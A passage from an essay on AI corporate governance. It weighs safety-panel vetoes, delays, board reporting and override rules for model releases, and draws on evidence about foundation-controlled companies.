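Vaguer veto rules help with unexpected dangers, but owners cannot know in advance how much power they have given away. Fried and Reiter note that many AI projects probably raise some question of safety or security, so the OpenAI committee's veto may cover a wide range of decisions.

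A sensible compromise is to keep the procedure fixed but allow the tests to change. The company and the panel could review the tests every year, with the old ones staying in force until both agreed on new ones, so the company could not escape the veto by refusing to negotiate. It might be stuck with outdated tests for a while, but an expiry date would be riskier for the public because the company could wait for the veto to lapse.

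### Rivals and insiders

A veto binds only one company, so Fried and Reiter expect rivals to rush into the profitable work that company gives up for safety reasons, and key engineers may take an abandoned project to another company. In the illustration, if rivals would cause the same harm anyway in nine cases out of ten, a veto would prevent only $1 billion of harm for each dangerous release it stopped, and advice would be better even for society.

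The value of a veto over one company's research depends on the danger. If criminals can use any sufficiently capable model to attack hospitals, holding one model back may delay the attacks by only a few months, though hospitals could use that time to repair their systems. If the danger is a fault in one company's model or weak security in its laboratory, stopping the work prevents the accident whatever its rivals do. A veto is best suited to this second kind of danger. Dangers that any competitor could reproduce call for rules that bind the whole industry. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who think AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

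Hassabis stopped looking to governance structures and relied on his influence inside Google. Insiders hear about problems early and can change a project before the company has spent billions on it, whereas an outside panel may not see the model until it is finished. But insiders' influence usually ends with their jobs, and many own shares in the company.

A company can have both respected insiders and a veto. In the illustration, respected insiders raise the share of sound warnings that managers heed, and if they raise it far enough, the veto's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A veto is most useful when the insiders have lost an argument they should have won, or when the people with influence are pushing for the launch.

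### Companies controlled by foundations

Owners may also fear that people with no stake in the profits will ruin the company. The evidence from outside AI is fairly reassuring. Nonprofit foundations control many successful businesses, including the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The foundations' board members gain little personally from higher profits, and no hostile bidder can remove them.

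*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared 97 listed companies controlled by foundations with others of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-controlled companies earned an annual return on assets about 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets. Among foundation-controlled companies, unlisted ones earned better returns than listed ones, perhaps because outside shareholders push for short-term profits.

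Schröder and Thomsen do not claim that foundation control is inherently better. Founders may be more likely to choose it for companies that are already doing well, although the foundations in the study had held their stakes for an average of 44 years. Several foundations that control companies helped pay for the research. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people without a profit motive will usually run a business badly.

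Thomsen also finds that foundation-controlled companies borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often. Replacing managers less often could be a weakness in a safety body, which may need to challenge a chief executive who has done very well for the company.

A bigger problem with applying this evidence to AI is that nonprofits control businesses for different reasons. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) uses the idea of a "purposeful enterprise" to explain why businesses can thrive without shareholder control. Eldar and Orberg object that such accounts lump together nonprofits that control a business to raise money for their charitable work and nonprofits that control one to make it follow a social mission. The Hershey Trust, which controls the chocolate company, needs profits to pay for a school, whereas OpenAI's foundation might have to give up profits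 to keep people safe.

The success of Hershey or Novo Nordisk therefore shows that a company can prosper without profit-seeking owners in control, but it gives little evidence of whether a foundation would stop a lucrative project. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that foundations seem to do best when their directors keep some distance from the company's managers and think of themselves as its owners. Nearly all the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, so they have little distance from its managers. Anthropic's trustees have more, but their one-year terms may make it harder for them to feel like owners.

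### Between advice and a veto

A company that refuses a veto may accept a weaker power, such as a right for the panel to delay a release for 30 days and require a written answer to its objections. This would cost much less than a veto. Suppose a delay costs $30 million, a tenth of the cost of blocking a safe model, and the owners still bear $1 billion of the harm from a dangerous one. The delay would pay for itself, even for the owners, if the extra time led the company to fix about a fifth of the dangerous models it would otherwise have released. But managers who have already made up their minds can wait 30 days and release the model anyway, so their written answer should go to the directors as well as the panel.

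Another option is a veto that the company's directors can override. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an override should require the same share of votes as the veto received. If a five-person panel voted four to one against releasing a model, a board of ten would need eight votes to release it. If the panel split three to two, six would be enough. The company could then overrule a narrowly supported objection fairly easily, but would need broad agreement among its directors to overrule a nearly unanimous one. This works less well if the directors usually vote with the chief executive.

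Voting thresholds can also weaken outsiders. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's charter before its flotation allowed some board decisions to require either the consent of a particular director, apparently one chosen by investors, or at least 61 per cent of the directors' votes. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, or 57 per cent, so the directors it chose could block those decisions but not make them alone.

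Ignoring advice is more embarrassing if the company must publish the panel's vote and its own reply before the launch. Some details should stay secret, because a full description of how a model helps people break into hospitals could help criminals. The panel could publish its conclusion and give the evidence to the directors or a government agency. Publicity is less effective if customers and staff want the model anyway.

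The easiest improvement is to let the panel report directly to the board of directors, preferably to a risk committee. Managers then couldn't soften a warning before it reached the directors. The directors would also find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them, but they could still decide to go ahead with the launch.

A company can combine these forms. For example, a panel might report to the directors on every model, delay the few that failed a test, and have a veto over only the most dangerous. The table assumes that a contract or the company's charter sets out the panel's rights clearly.

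| Form | Legal force | Access to information | Speed | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to managers | None | What managers choose to share, unless a contract promises more | Managers need not wait | The company |
| Direct reporting to the board of directors | Directors must respond in good faith but can reject the advice | Better if the panel can question staff itself | Depends on how soon the directors meet | The board of directors, unless a contract protects it |
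| Mandatory publication | The company must publish the objection but can still release the model | Enough to explain the objection, with some details kept secret | A few days or weeks | Both parties to the contract, or either when it ends |
| Delay with reasons | The company must wait for a fixed period | Good if the period starts only when the panel has the test results | Weeks, with a known end date | Both parties to the contract, or either when it ends |
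| Veto with an override | Binding unless enough directors vote to overrule it | Good, because the company needs either approval or an override | Weeks, plus time for a board vote | Depends on the document that creates it |
| Full veto | Binding on the decisions it covers | Good, because the company needs approval, though managers may still be selective | May block a release indefinitely | Both parties to a contract; the board and shareholders for a charter clause; the parent alone for a clause in a subsidiary's rules |
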